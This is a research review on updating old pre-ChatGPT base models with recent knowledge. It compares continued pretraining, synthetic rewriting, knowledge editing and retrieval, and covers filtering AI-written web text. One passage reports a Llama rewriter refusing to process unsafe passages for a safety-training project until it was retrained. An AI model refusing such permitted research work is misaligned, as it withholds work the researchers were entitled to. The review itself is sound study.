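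Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that stronger weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) during pretraining left models better able to learn later, even when it made them look worse at first.

In the only direct test on Pythia, Gupta and colleagues found no such effect. The 410-million-parameter model learned SlimPajama no faster from earlier checkpoints than from the final one. This is evidence against a steady decline in the model's capacity to learn during training, and it suggests that Pythia's 300 billion tokens did not use up that capacity.

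However, a model can learn from new text without being able to use what it learned. Gemma 3 1B was trained on 2 trillion tokens but scored only 0.43 on multiple-choice questions about events after its cutoff. A Pythia model trained on a seventh as many tokens might score close to chance both before and after a refresh, even if the refresh clearly improved its predictions of recent text.

### Runs on models from before ChatGPT

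No published experiment seems to have taken a base model from before ChatGPT, trained it on filtered text from after 2022, and scored it on dated questions. The six models in the news experiment had already trained on text from after ChatGPT's release, and Öncel and colleagues describe no filter for AI-written pages. Some of what looks like new knowledge could therefore have come from chatbot-written summaries of the news. A filter would remove these summaries, but it could also remove human-written pages that the models were learning from.

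The new text also ended only 18 months after the cutoff of most of the models, whereas a Pile-trained model is missing more than six years. The gains grew with distance from the cutoff. Llama 3.2 3B improved by 0.027 on events from the first half of 2024, 0.049 on the second half and 0.084 on the first half of 2025. Splitting the update into three rounds, each covering six months of text, gave nearly the same final scores as a single pass. Both results are encouraging for longer gaps, but neither covers more than 18 months.

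News may also be harder to find in recent crawls. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, every model's accuracy declined faster on events after September 2021. One suggested cause is that more websites have blocked crawlers since ChatGPT's release.

In *Efficient Continual Pre-training for Building Domain Specific Large Language Models*, Xie, Aggarwal and Ahmad (2023) came closest to refreshing an old base model. They trained Pythia models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters on 24 billion tokens of financial news and company filings, without replay. They held the learning rate constant at the lowest value from Pythia's original schedule, $1.2\times10^{-5}$ for the larger model. Training the larger model took 18 days on one cloud machine, so 6 billion tokens would take four or five days.

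The evidence that the larger model learned about recent events consists of a few sample answers. When asked what a SPAC is (a company that raises money to merge with another and take it public), the original Pythia wrote that it was short for "Space", while the updated model gave a roughly correct description. When asked about the Federal Reserve's latest policy against inflation, the updated model wrote about interest rate rises in September 2022, but said they were a quarter of a point, when that month's increase was three-quarters of a point.

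Because the subject matter was narrow, the smaller model's score on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday situations continue, fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. Training on a selected tenth of the text usually did less damage. When the selection favoured documents similar to the test tasks, financial scores were higher than with the full set, though they varied a lot between runs. Selecting the documents that a small Pythia model predicted least well did not help, although these might be expected to contain more new knowledge.

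The *TiC-LM* runs are also a partial example. Their checkpoints up to late 2022 were clean base models, and training then continued on the snapshots from 2023 and 2024. But the processing did not remove AI-written text, and the dated tests measured only how well the models predicted text.

Ibrahim and colleagues released checkpoints for most of their models, so someone could test a refreshed Pile model on questions about 2021 and 2022 without any further training. SlimPajama derives from RedPajama, which ends soon after ChatGPT's release, so the refreshed models should have been trained on little assistant text. But they may answer few of the questions correctly, because RedPajama contains many outdated copies of Wikipedia articles.

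## Rewriting new documents so that a model learns them

Plain continued pretraining brought only small gains on questions about recent news. One likely reason is that many facts appear only once or twice in a new corpus. A model can learn to predict a document almost perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about it. Developers usually deal with this by having a language model rewrite each document many times, but this normally puts chatbot text back into the training data of a base model meant to be free of it.

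### Memorised but out of reach

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied the problem with 100,000 invented people. A program filled in templates to write a six-sentence biography of each person, giving their birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and then asked them about the other half.

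| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in random order | 96.6% |

Models trained on one biography per person predicted the text almost perfectly but could rarely answer questions about it. Training a larger model on the biographies 1,350 times did not help.

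To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to extract a person's details from the model's internal vectors partway through a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned something like "whoever was born on 2 October 1996 and studied at MIT works at Meta", which doesn't help when a question contains only the person's name. With five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could extract all six details as soon as the name appeared. ROME's edits rely on the same link between a name and its facts.

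These models trained only on biographies, so the result probably overstates the problem for a model that has already trained on the web. Adding questions and answers about half the people to the pretraining data raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. But four-fifths of the entries in that mix were questions, far more than in any ordinary corpus.

### How quickly a new fact fades

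Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tested a more realistic case in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and inserted 120 short passages of invented facts, such as the history of a government of Mars. The models received each passage once, ten times in the same words, or ten times in different words, with 100 training steps between exposures.

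Every exposure immediately made the right words more probable, and the gain then began to fade. If $R(t)$ is the share of the gain left $t$ steps after its peak, then roughly

$$R(t_2) \approx R(t_1) - a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}.$$

The model therefore lost as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Exact repeats produced larger gains than paraphrases, but their gains faded faster, and the two were about equal by the end of the run.

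If a model forgets what it gained from seeing a fact before it sees that fact again, the gains don't accumulate, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is why models fail to learn rare facts. They also estimated that a model trained with batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048 would completely forget what it gained dozens of times sooner, measured in training tokens. A researcher refreshing Pythia on one machine with small batches could therefore lose facts that a larger run would keep.

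The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. The amount of earlier training, from 170 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, made no significant difference, which agrees with what Gupta and colleagues found for Pythia.

### EntiGraph

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, create the missing variety with a method called EntiGraph. They first prompt a language model to list the people, places, concepts and other entities in a document. They then supply the document again, name two or three of those entities and ask how they relate. A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so even a short one can produce a lot of text.

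The researchers started with 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. They used GPT-4 Turbo to expand these to 455 million tokens, or 350 for each original token. They then trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on the expanded text, with some replay, and asked it four-option questions about the articles without showing it the articles.

| Training | Articles not available | With retrieval |
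|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| EntiGraph | 56.2% | 62.6% |

EntiGraph training alone thus produced 80% of the improvement that retrieval did. Adding retrieval after the training gained another 6.4 points, whereas adding the training to retrieval gained only 2.3. Retrieval was unusually easy here, because the search found the right article for 99.6% of questions.

Training on the original articles alone made the model worse. Simple rephrasing helped, but its benefit grew slowly as the team added more text. With EntiGraph, each doubling of the generated text raised accuracy by about the same amount, up to the full 455 million tokens.

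Rewriting adds no new facts, but it can state outright what a source only implies. If one page links A to B and another links B to C, a passage about A and C makes the third link explicit. Yang, Band and colleagues model accuracy after $t$ generated passages as

$$\text{accuracy}(t) \approx p + C\Big(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\Big).$$

Here $p$ is the share of links that the source states, and $C$ sets how many more a reader could deduce. Some links are easier to reach than others, so the formula divides them into types, where $\mu(k)$ is the fraction of links of type $k$ and $a_k$ is the chance that one new passage states a link of that type. The formula closely fits the measured scores. It also implies a ceiling, because rewriting can't supply a fact that doesn't follow from the source.

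### Active Reading and fixed prompts

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) have a model propose its own study strategies for each document, such as building a timeline or inventing a quiz, and then write new text by applying each one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words from each rewriting method and tested it on obscure questions about Wikipedia articles and on questions about company filings.

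| Training or prompt | Wikipedia questions | Company filings |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Documents repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, general strategies | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| No training, right document in the prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |

All the rewriting methods eventually covered most of the answers, so coverage explains little of the difference. Active Reading's texts varied more, and the team thinks this is the more likely explanation.

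These scores come from a small set of documents. Adding 16 times as many Wikipedia articles lowered recall substantially, until the team raised the learning rate and mixed in much more ordinary pretraining text. A final model trained on 1 trillion generated tokens covering all of Wikipedia scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, the full benchmark that the Wikipedia questions come from, up from 7.3%. Its score on a test of short programming problems fell from 48.0% to 39.4%. A refresh covering everything since 2020 would be closer in scale to this final run than to the runs in the table.

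The strongest recent result comes from *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a simpler method. It repeatedly applies seven fixed prompts for rewrites such as a case study, a discussion between two readers or a teacher's explanation. With the same number of training tokens, this matched or beat both EntiGraph and Active Reading. On questions about 200 Wikipedia passages, accuracy rose from 58.2% with five rewrites per passage to 70.7% with 27.

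### The cost for a clean model

A post-trained model normally writes this extra text, so all of it is assistant text. EntiGraph's 455 million tokens cover only 265 documents, but they are three-quarters the size of the fine-tuning dialogues in Šekrst's example. Filtering with a perfect AI-text detector would remove the whole EntiGraph corpus and leave only the original articles, and training on those did not work.

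Larger projects use similar proportions of original and rewritten text. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) describes continued pretraining in Portuguese on 10 billion original tokens and about 30 billion rewritten ones.

The rewrites also add commentary to the source's facts. Yang (2026), in *Continually self-improving AI*, reports that of 150 sentences checked from the EntiGraph corpus, about 53% were subjective, and the source supported 94% of the rest. The subjective sentences are GPT-4's commentary, where a chatbot's habits of judgement and phrasing can most easily appear.

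Some developers want the rewriting model to pass its behaviour on to the model trained on its output. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) have a post-trained model rewrite the continuations of unsafe passages so that a newer model learns safer behaviour during pretraining. The Llama model they first chose refused to handle unsafe passages until they trained it to rewrite them. A rewriter could also refuse news about wars or crimes, and any refusals left in the rewritten corpus would become training examples of refusing.

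### Rewrites by the clean model

A clean base model could do the rewriting itself, from examples instead of instructions. The prompt could show two articles, each followed by a retelling that a person wrote before 2022, and then the new article and a heading for its retelling. Wikipedia and its Simple English edition would supply such pairs. At 250 tokens each, the five texts take 1,250 of the 2,048 tokens available and leave about 800 for the answer.

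No published experiment seems to have tried this with a model from before ChatGPT. The nearest evidence suggests that the model rewriting the documents needn't be much stronger than the model learning from them. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025), Llama-2-7B learned about as much from its own paraphrases as from GPT-4o's. Lin and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model learned slightly more from text generated by a model of its own size than from text generated by a 70-billion-parameter model. When Yang replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in EntiGraph, accuracy was lower, but adding more generated text still raised it at the same rate.

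But GPT-J would probably write worse rewrites than any of the models in these experiments. The Llama in Yang's test was post-trained, and Lin and colleagues wrote their prompts as instructions, including one not to open with "Here's the paragraph". Tang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B both to rewrite documents and to learn from them in one experiment, but Qwen2.5 base models already answer questions like a chatbot.

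Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, avoid instructions altogether. They find pairs of similar documents $(d_1, d_2)$ in a model's own pretraining data and train the model to write the second from the first, by maximising

$$\sum_{(d_1,d_2)} \log P(d_2 \mid d_1).$$

The model then writes new documents related to existing ones, and the team pretrains a new model on both. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion real tokens and 75 billion generated ones scored 2.3 points higher on question answering than a baseline that only repeated the real text. Training on 20 times as much real text gained 5.5 points over the same baseline. The questions tested general knowledge, so it is unclear how well the method teaches particular new facts.

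In that run, 15.1% of the generated documents contained verifiable errors, compared with 1.8% of real ones, and 25.6% had drifted off the subject. In a larger run, the error rate fell to 8.7% and the off-topic rate to 7.8%. In one example, the original complains that a San Diego café's baristas can't make excellent espresso, while the generated version calls them amazing.

To use this for a refresh, a researcher could train the writer on pairs from the Pile and then give it recent articles. Its mistakes would probably tend to be outdated information. Given an article about Governor Maura Healey, GPT-J might write a companion piece that calls her the attorney general, and training on that piece would reinforce the old job title that the refresh is meant to replace. A program could reject any rewrite containing names, dates or numbers that aren't in the source. This would catch many invented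 details but not a reversed opinion of a café, and it would also discard some good rewrites.

### Templates and deliberate noise

Templates can restate facts without a language model. The biographies in the first table came from templates, so mechanical variety can be enough to make facts retrievable, at least for a small model trained from scratch. A researcher could take election results from a database and generate dozens of sentences about each winner, some starting with the person and others with the office, to cover both directions of the fact. But templates, like triples, can't explain a new software library. Thousands of formulaic sentences could also shift the model's style, though not towards a chatbot's.

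Shuffling the sentences of real articles is harder than shuffling biographies, because a sentence beginning with "she" may end up before the sentence that names her. A program could first replace pronouns with full names, which Allen-Zhu and Li found helped models even without shuffling.

Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, add variety by damaging the text. On each pass, their method replaces a random selection of the input tokens, while the model still has to predict the original ones:

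$$L = -\sum_t \log P(s_t \mid \tilde{s}_{<t})$$

Here $s_t$ is the correct token and $\tilde{s}_{<t}$ is the damaged text before it. The model never trains on exactly the same input twice, so it can't depend on one particular sequence of words. Replacing 15–30% of tokens worked best.

Across four sets of documents, average accuracy was 17.6% after ordinary training and 27.7% with random replacements. On documents about invented companies, a version that masks tokens matched training on ten times as much rephrased text, using about 15% of the computation. Combining damaged text with rewrites did better still, so damaging the text is only a partial substitute for rewriting it. Pulivarthi and colleagues tested only post-trained models, but the training is ordinary next-token prediction, adds no assistant text, and should work on a base model.

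### Several human accounts

People already write far more than 27 independent reports about a major event, such as an election or an earthquake, and each report has its own order and emphasis. A researcher could group recent pages by event and keep several accounts of each in the corpus. However, many news sites print the same agency report, and those copies count as exact repeats.

No experiment here measures how well such grouping works, but Allen-Zhu and Li offer indirect support. When they gave some of their invented people many varied biographies, accuracy also rose for the people who had just one. Heavily reported events might similarly help a model learn about less prominent ones. Chang and colleagues' findings suggest spreading the accounts through the training run, close enough together that the model sees each one before the gain from the previous one has faded.

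Accounts written by people keep the facts and the style of real writing, but they have to come from the recent web and pass the same AI-text filter as everything else. They also cover some functions much better than others. Programmers have used `pandas.concat` in many different programs, while a new function in a minor library may have only one page of documentation. A researcher could train on that page with random replacements, or simply put it in the prompt.

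## The three remedies tested on the same questions

A few teams have tried several remedies on the same questions. This matters because scores from separate benchmarks can't show which remedy works best. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) compares editing, fine-tuning and retrieval on events from January 2024 to October 2025. It applies all three to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model with a cutoff of December 2023.

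### Events of 2024 and 2025

The team used a language model to extract 513 dated facts from Wikipedia about frequently changing subjects such as company leaders, sports transfers and product releases. One group of facts tracks who has held the title of world's richest person, which changed hands six times in the period. A one-date question asks who held it on 20 August 2025. Harder questions ask for everyone who held it during 2024, or which company's rising share price made Elon Musk lose the title on 10 September 2025. The answer to the latter is Oracle, which Larry Ellison co-founded. Another set covers earlier history, such as who was the richest person in March 2014.

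| Method | One date | Several dates | Several sources | Before 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 46.0% |
| ROME | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |
| MEMIT | 8.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| WISE | 11.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 46.9% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 71.2% | 4.1% | 10.2% | 35.1% |
| Plain retrieval | 80.3% | 39.9% | 17.0% | 10.8% |
| Retrieval with repeated searches | 64.5% | 47.3% | 32.2% | 6.3% |
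| Chronos (the team's own retrieval system) | 92.4% | 63.8% | 61.0% | 50.5% |

On one-date questions, retrieval worked best, fine-tuning was a fairly close second, and editing either didn't help or did harm. WISE, an editing method that keeps its changes in a separate copy of some weights, did less damage than ROME and MEMIT but taught the model almost nothing.

The test is hard for knowledge editors because they must store several answers for one subject. After the edits, the model edited with WISE named Elon Musk as the richest person on all five 2024 dates shown, and was right on two of them. The later edits had overwritten the earlier ones. A researcher who only needs the current office-holder would make one edit per subject and avoid this conflict.

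The fine-tuning score probably overstates how well training works. Liu, Cao and Li give the training settings (rank 8, a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, five epochs) but not the training text. The benchmark has one single-date question for each of its 513 facts, so they very likely trained the model on the same facts they tested, perhaps in nearly the same words. Learning facts this way is much easier than learning them from web pages, where the six models that Öncel and colleagues updated gained only about 0.04 in macro-F1 on recent news. Training on the tested facts would also explain why the fine-tuned model correctly answered 71% of questions about single facts but only 4% of those that combine several.

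Retrieval had an easy task too. It searched a collection of 513 one-line facts, one of which contained the answer to each single-date question.

### Several dates, and dates before the cutoff

Plain retrieval does worse when a question covers a period of time. It puts four facts in the prompt, but a question such as who was richest during 2024 has five relevant records. An answer must match the correct one exactly, so one missing name makes it wrong. The vectors that retrievers compare also represent dates poorly, so a search may return a record about the right subject from the wrong year.

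Chronos therefore adds the date to the ranking. A fact's score is

$$0.75\,s + 0.25\,e^{-\Delta/180},$$

where $s$ is its similarity to the search terms and $\Delta$ is the number of days between the fact and the period in question. A fact from inside the period gains 0.25, and one from 180 days outside it gains 0.09. Chronos then sorts the facts into a timeline, plus a separate one for each person or organisation, and lets the model fill in missing facts or search for them. With GPT-4o, removing the date term lowered the score on several-date questions from 66.5% to 57.8%, and removing the separate timelines lowered it to 49.5%.

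Plain retrieval cut Llama's score on older history from 46.0% to 10.8% and GPT-4o's from 61.3% to 9.9%, but the prompt told the models to use only the retrieved facts, all from 2024 or 2025. A model that followed this instruction could hardly answer a question about 2014.

Chronos brought Llama's score back to 50.5%, though its date-aware search contributed little. In the tests with GPT-4o, removing that search lowered the score on older history by 1.8 points, while removing history reconstruction lowered it by 57.7. In history reconstruction, the model lists relevant events from its own memory, and the program adds them to the timeline.

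An old base model might fail at this step, because Chronos relies on detailed instructions and requires some replies in a strict data format. For questions that state a date, a simpler fix is to have a program leave the documents out of the prompt when the date falls before the model's cutoff.

### Half a million updates

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, tested much longer sequences of updates. Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, has 506,035 question-answer pairs based on changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, between February and July 2024. They updated five models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in eight rounds.

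ROME and MEMIT broke Llama 2 7B within the first few hundred edits. WISE lasted longer, but by 10,000 edits the model was no more accurate than before editing. These edits were applied sequentially, which also ruined GPT-J. MEMIT's success with 10,000 edits was in a single batch, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Fine-tuning with LoRA worked better than editing for roughly the first 100,000 updates. Its scores then fell, in some tests below the original model's. Blending the old and new LoRA weights after each round largely prevented this. The blended version learned less at first but kept improving, and later rounds sometimes helped it with earlier facts.

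Retrieval did best by a wide margin and was almost perfect on the training questions, but its collection contained those same questions with their answers, so it only had to find an exact match. Accuracy fell to 78.6% when the team reworded the questions and to 66.2% when it rewrote them in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. Scores on reworded questions from earlier rounds also fell as the collection grew, because there were more similar entries that the search could mistake for the right one.

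Accuracy barely improved on questions that combine two facts. For example, to say which company makes the product that podcasts are named after, a model must know that the word "podcast" comes from the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. The question doesn't mention the iPod, so a search is unlikely to find the second fact. Retrieval found both facts for only 10% of the two-fact questions, and even then the models struggled to combine them.

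### Weekly updates from cancer research

In *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning beat retrieval. The benchmark uses published comparisons of cancer treatments, each finding one treatment superior, inferior or no different. The team gave five post-trained models 283 findings from 2025 onwards, in 48 weekly batches, and compared twelve methods. Before the updates, the models averaged 35% on the main question, about the same as guessing.

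Each finding comes with several tests of whether a model can use the finding as well as repeat it. The table shows changes in percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MEMOIR is a recent editor that stores its edits in a separate memory, and LoRA-Merge is fine-tuning with merged updates. GPT-4o graded the last two tests.

| Method | Original question | Paraphrase | Treatments in reverse order | Open comparison | Treatment recommendation |
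|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | −8.4 | −12.6 | −18.2 | −66.3 | −29.9 |
| MEMOIR | +57.7 | +51.5 | +13.7 | −1.6 | −1.1 |
| LoRA-Merge | +65.0 | +54.8 | +31.0 | +2.3 | +1.1 |
| Keyword retrieval | +10.8 | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| Right abstract in the prompt | +29.5 | +20.1 | +26.7 | +19.8 | +47.3 |

Thede, Atri and colleagues compare the first column to accuracy on training data. The gains from fine-tuning carried over to paraphrases and partly to reversed comparisons, but hardly at all to open-ended answers. A model could correctly label one treatment as superior and still not recommend it. Scores rose sharply when the prompt contained the right abstract, so those tests were not impossible.

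Retrieval did badly mainly because it had to search years of abstracts about similar trials. The right abstract was among the top three results for 40% of the original questions. It was never there for recommendations, because those prompts don't name the treatments. Poor search can't be the whole explanation, though, because keyword search found the right abstract for 49% of paraphrases, yet the score didn't rise. The wrong abstracts in the same prompt may have misled the model.

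Fine-tuning had drawbacks that retrieval avoided. LoRA-Merge raised Llama's accuracy by 53.7 points on findings from the batch it had just been trained on, but by 25.4 points on findings from earlier batches. SEEKR, which also replays earlier training examples, kept 37.1 points of its initial 52.9-point gain. Fine-tuning did little harm to most models' knowledge of other cancer treatments, although a medical version of Llama 3 lost 21 to 31 points. MEMIT lowered the ordinary Llama's score on these other treatments by 56 points.

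MEMIT doesn't always fail this badly. When the team tried it on WikiBigEdit facts with two models, accuracy rose by 38 points on the original questions and fell by only 2 points on neighbouring facts. But accuracy on questions that combine two facts did not improve with MEMIT or the three other methods in that test.

### Base models trained on ordinary articles

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) reports the oldest of these tests and the closest to refreshing a base model. It used two base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and one post-trained model, Orca 2. It continued their next-token training on Wikipedia passages about US events from August to November 2023, after the models' cutoffs. GPT-4 wrote 910 four-option questions from the same passages, and people checked them.

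| Training and prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training, question only | 35.3% | 48.1% |
| No training, with retrieval | 58.5% | 87.5% |
| Trained on the passages | 21.9% | 50.4% |
| Trained on ten paraphrases of each | 39.2% | 58.8% |
| Trained on the passages, with retrieval | 32.6% | 81.0% |
| Trained on the paraphrases, with retrieval | 52.0% | 83.0% |

Training on the passages barely helped Mistral and lowered Llama 2's accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. Paraphrases helped both models, and accuracy rose as more were added. Retrieval did far better, but the test favoured it because each question came from a single passage in the searched collection.

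Most of the disagreement between the four teams comes from two choices, which the next table compares.

| Test | What retrieval searched | What fine-tuning used |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Cao and Li | 513 one-line facts | Not stated, probably the same facts |
| WikiBigEdit | The training questions and answers | The same questions and answers |
| MedKIT | Abstracts of new and older trials | The findings, as questions |
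| Ovadia and colleagues | Wikipedia passages | The same passages, or paraphrases |

Retrieval did best whenever the collection contained a short text that closely matched the question, but it lost in MedKIT, where many documents looked alike. Fine-tuning did well when the training text was close to the test question and poorly when the model had to learn from ordinary articles. In a real refresh from the web, both methods would face the harder case, with a huge collection to search and only ordinary pages to train on. Their high scores therefore overstate how well they would work for an old base model.

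The poor results for sequential editing are more consistent, but none of the four tests shows that a single batch of a few thousand MEMIT edits would fail on facts with only one current answer.

None of the teams compared its updated models with a similar model trained on newer text, so we can't tell from their scores what share of the knowledge gap the updates closed. They also didn't measure whether the updates made the models write or refuse more like a chatbot, and some of the training text could easily have had that effect. GPT-3.5 wrote the training questions for WikiBigEdit, which total 6.9 million tokens with their answers, and GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases that Ovadia and colleagues used. People wrote MedKIT's question templates, but each template begins by telling the model that it is a knowledgeable medical assistant. Training a clean base model on thousands of such prompts would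 teach it to act as an assistant, which researchers want to avoid.

### Retrieval after training

In the test on 2023 events, refreshing the weights and then adding documents to the prompt did worse than retrieval alone. With the better training text, Mistral fell from 87.5% to 83.0% and Llama 2 from 58.5% to 52.0%. Ovadia and colleagues suggest that training may have damaged other abilities, which could include using a passage in the prompt. On five academic subjects already covered in pretraining, adding training to retrieval sometimes helped a little and sometimes hurt.

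EntiGraph training, by contrast, slightly improved Llama 3 8B's score with retrieval, perhaps because it used far more varied text and some replay.

Su, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrievable Gradients*, combine the two in a different way. Their method, ReGrad, stores a small weight update for each document and applies it only when a question needs that document. For document $i$, the program computes the gradient $g_i$ of the ordinary next-token loss with respect to a set of LoRA weights $\theta$. When a question arrives, it finds the three most relevant documents and sets

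$$\theta_q = \theta - \alpha \odot (g_1 + g_2 + g_3),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the step size for each weight matrix and $\odot$ means that each matrix's gradient is multiplied by its own step size. After the answer, the program restores $\theta$, so updates never accumulate.

The table shows the average score of Llama 3.1 8B over nine tests of general, legal and medical knowledge.

| Method | Average score |
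|---|---|
| No documents | 50.3 |
| Continued training on the documents | 48.2 |
| Retrieval | 51.3 |
| Retrieval after fine-tuning on the tasks | 61.3 |
| ReGrad, no text in the prompt | 64.4 |
| ReGrad, with text in the prompt | 67.3 |

ReGrad also trains on example questions from the tasks, so the fair comparison is between the last row and retrieval after fine-tuning, a difference of 6 points. ReGrad needs this training to adjust $\theta$ and $\alpha$ until a gradient step that makes a document more predictable also helps the model answer questions about it. With unadjusted gradients, the models did worse than with no documents at all.

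This shows that temporary changes to the weights can help when combined with text in the prompt, but not that they can teach a model recent events. The documents were old, and Pythia and GPT-J had already trained on the medical abstracts, which came from the Pile. ReGrad's preparatory stage also trains the model to answer questions. Using question-and-answer pairs written by people before 2022 would keep assistant text out of that stage, but the stage would still be a form of post-training.

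## Filtering AI-written pages out of recent text

Continued pretraining depends more than the other remedies on distinguishing human writing from a chatbot's. It needs billions of tokens of recent text, far too many for people to check.

### How much of the web is AI-written

For the Pew Research Center's August 2026 report *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, or 490,000 in all. They ran each page through Open Pangram, an AI-text detector (a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote a document). In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Every snapshot includes many old pages, however, and among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was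 35%.

Two other estimates cover only new text. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford, also puts the AI-written share at about 35%, for websites published by mid-2025. Its sample was English-language sites from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. The marketing agency Graphite, in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, estimates that AI wrote about 50% of new articles from early 2025 to March 2026.

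Graphite's definition is stricter, because it counts only articles that are mostly AI-written, while Dolezal and colleagues also count partly AI-written sites. The difference therefore probably comes from which pages each team chose. Graphite kept only pages that its own classifier labelled as an article or a list and that had a publication date, at least 100 words and the hidden markup that identifies an article. Companies publish many such pages to attract search traffic, and a chatbot can produce them cheaply. A sample of all new websites also includes shops, clubs and personal pages.

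The hardest figure to reconcile with Pew's is the most recent. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-written or AI-edited text. Among pages only in English, the share was 32.8%, over three times Pew's figure. The gap is large on every type of domain:

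| Domain | Bestvater and colleagues, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Both teams used Open Pangram, but Visokay and colleagues corrected for its errors. In its simplest form, such a correction is

$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f},$$

where $m$ is the share of pages the detector flags, $f$ the share of human pages it wrongly flags, $s$ the share of AI-written pages it catches and $p$ the true share. Pew's 10%, with $f$ at 1% and $s$ at 72%, would become only about 13%, so the correction cannot explain most of the gap.

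The teams also scored different text. Visokay and colleagues extracted each page's main text and dropped pages where it was shorter than 500 characters, which removed 42% of the pages in the archive. Pew used Common Crawl's plain-text files, which often include menus and footers. The teams used different thresholds for the detector, too. It is unclear how much each choice contributed to the difference between their estimates, but a training corpus usually consists of main text extracted from fairly long pages, so the higher estimate may be closer to the share of AI-written pages in the text used for a refresh.

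By the same estimate, the share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

### Dates

The date of a snapshot is a very good filter for the years before ChatGPT, because a page in a 2021 snapshot cannot contain text written later, whatever date the page gives. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on 20,100 pages from snapshots between 2019 and 2021, and it flagged two. A model trained on the Pile needs text from early 2020 onwards, so old snapshots can supply more than two and a half of its missing years with almost no chatbot text.

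Publication dates are of limited use for selecting pages from later snapshots that were written before November 2022. Pew Research Center found a publication date in the code of only 10% to 15% of pages. Publishers sometimes give false dates, and a page may keep its original date after someone has rewritten it with a chatbot. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) discarded 2.5% of the pages in one analysis because their dates were clearly wrong, for example later than the day the crawler copied the page.

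Pages from before ChatGPT's release can't describe later events. For text written after the release, a filter has to separate human-written pages from AI-written ones of the same age.

### Trusted sources

A researcher could keep only sites that rarely publish AI text, such as university and government sites. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of .edu pages in 2026, but it had also flagged about 0.5% of them in 2021, so perhaps half of the recent flags are mistakes. Even the higher estimates for .edu and .gov are around 6%. Although these sites are a good source on topics such as new tax rules, they cover football transfers and new programming tools poorly.

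Newspapers cover more of the news but contain more AI-written text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), an audit that Visokay and colleagues cite, detected AI use in roughly 9% of 186,000 articles published in summer 2025. Most of the AI use was in small local papers, so using only large national papers would give cleaner text but lose much of the local news.

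Filtering by a domain's popularity helps somewhat. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by how many other well-linked domains link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the highest-ranked group, which includes Wikimedia, Harvard and the *Financial Times*, and on 27.5% in the lowest-ranked group, which consists mostly of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites.

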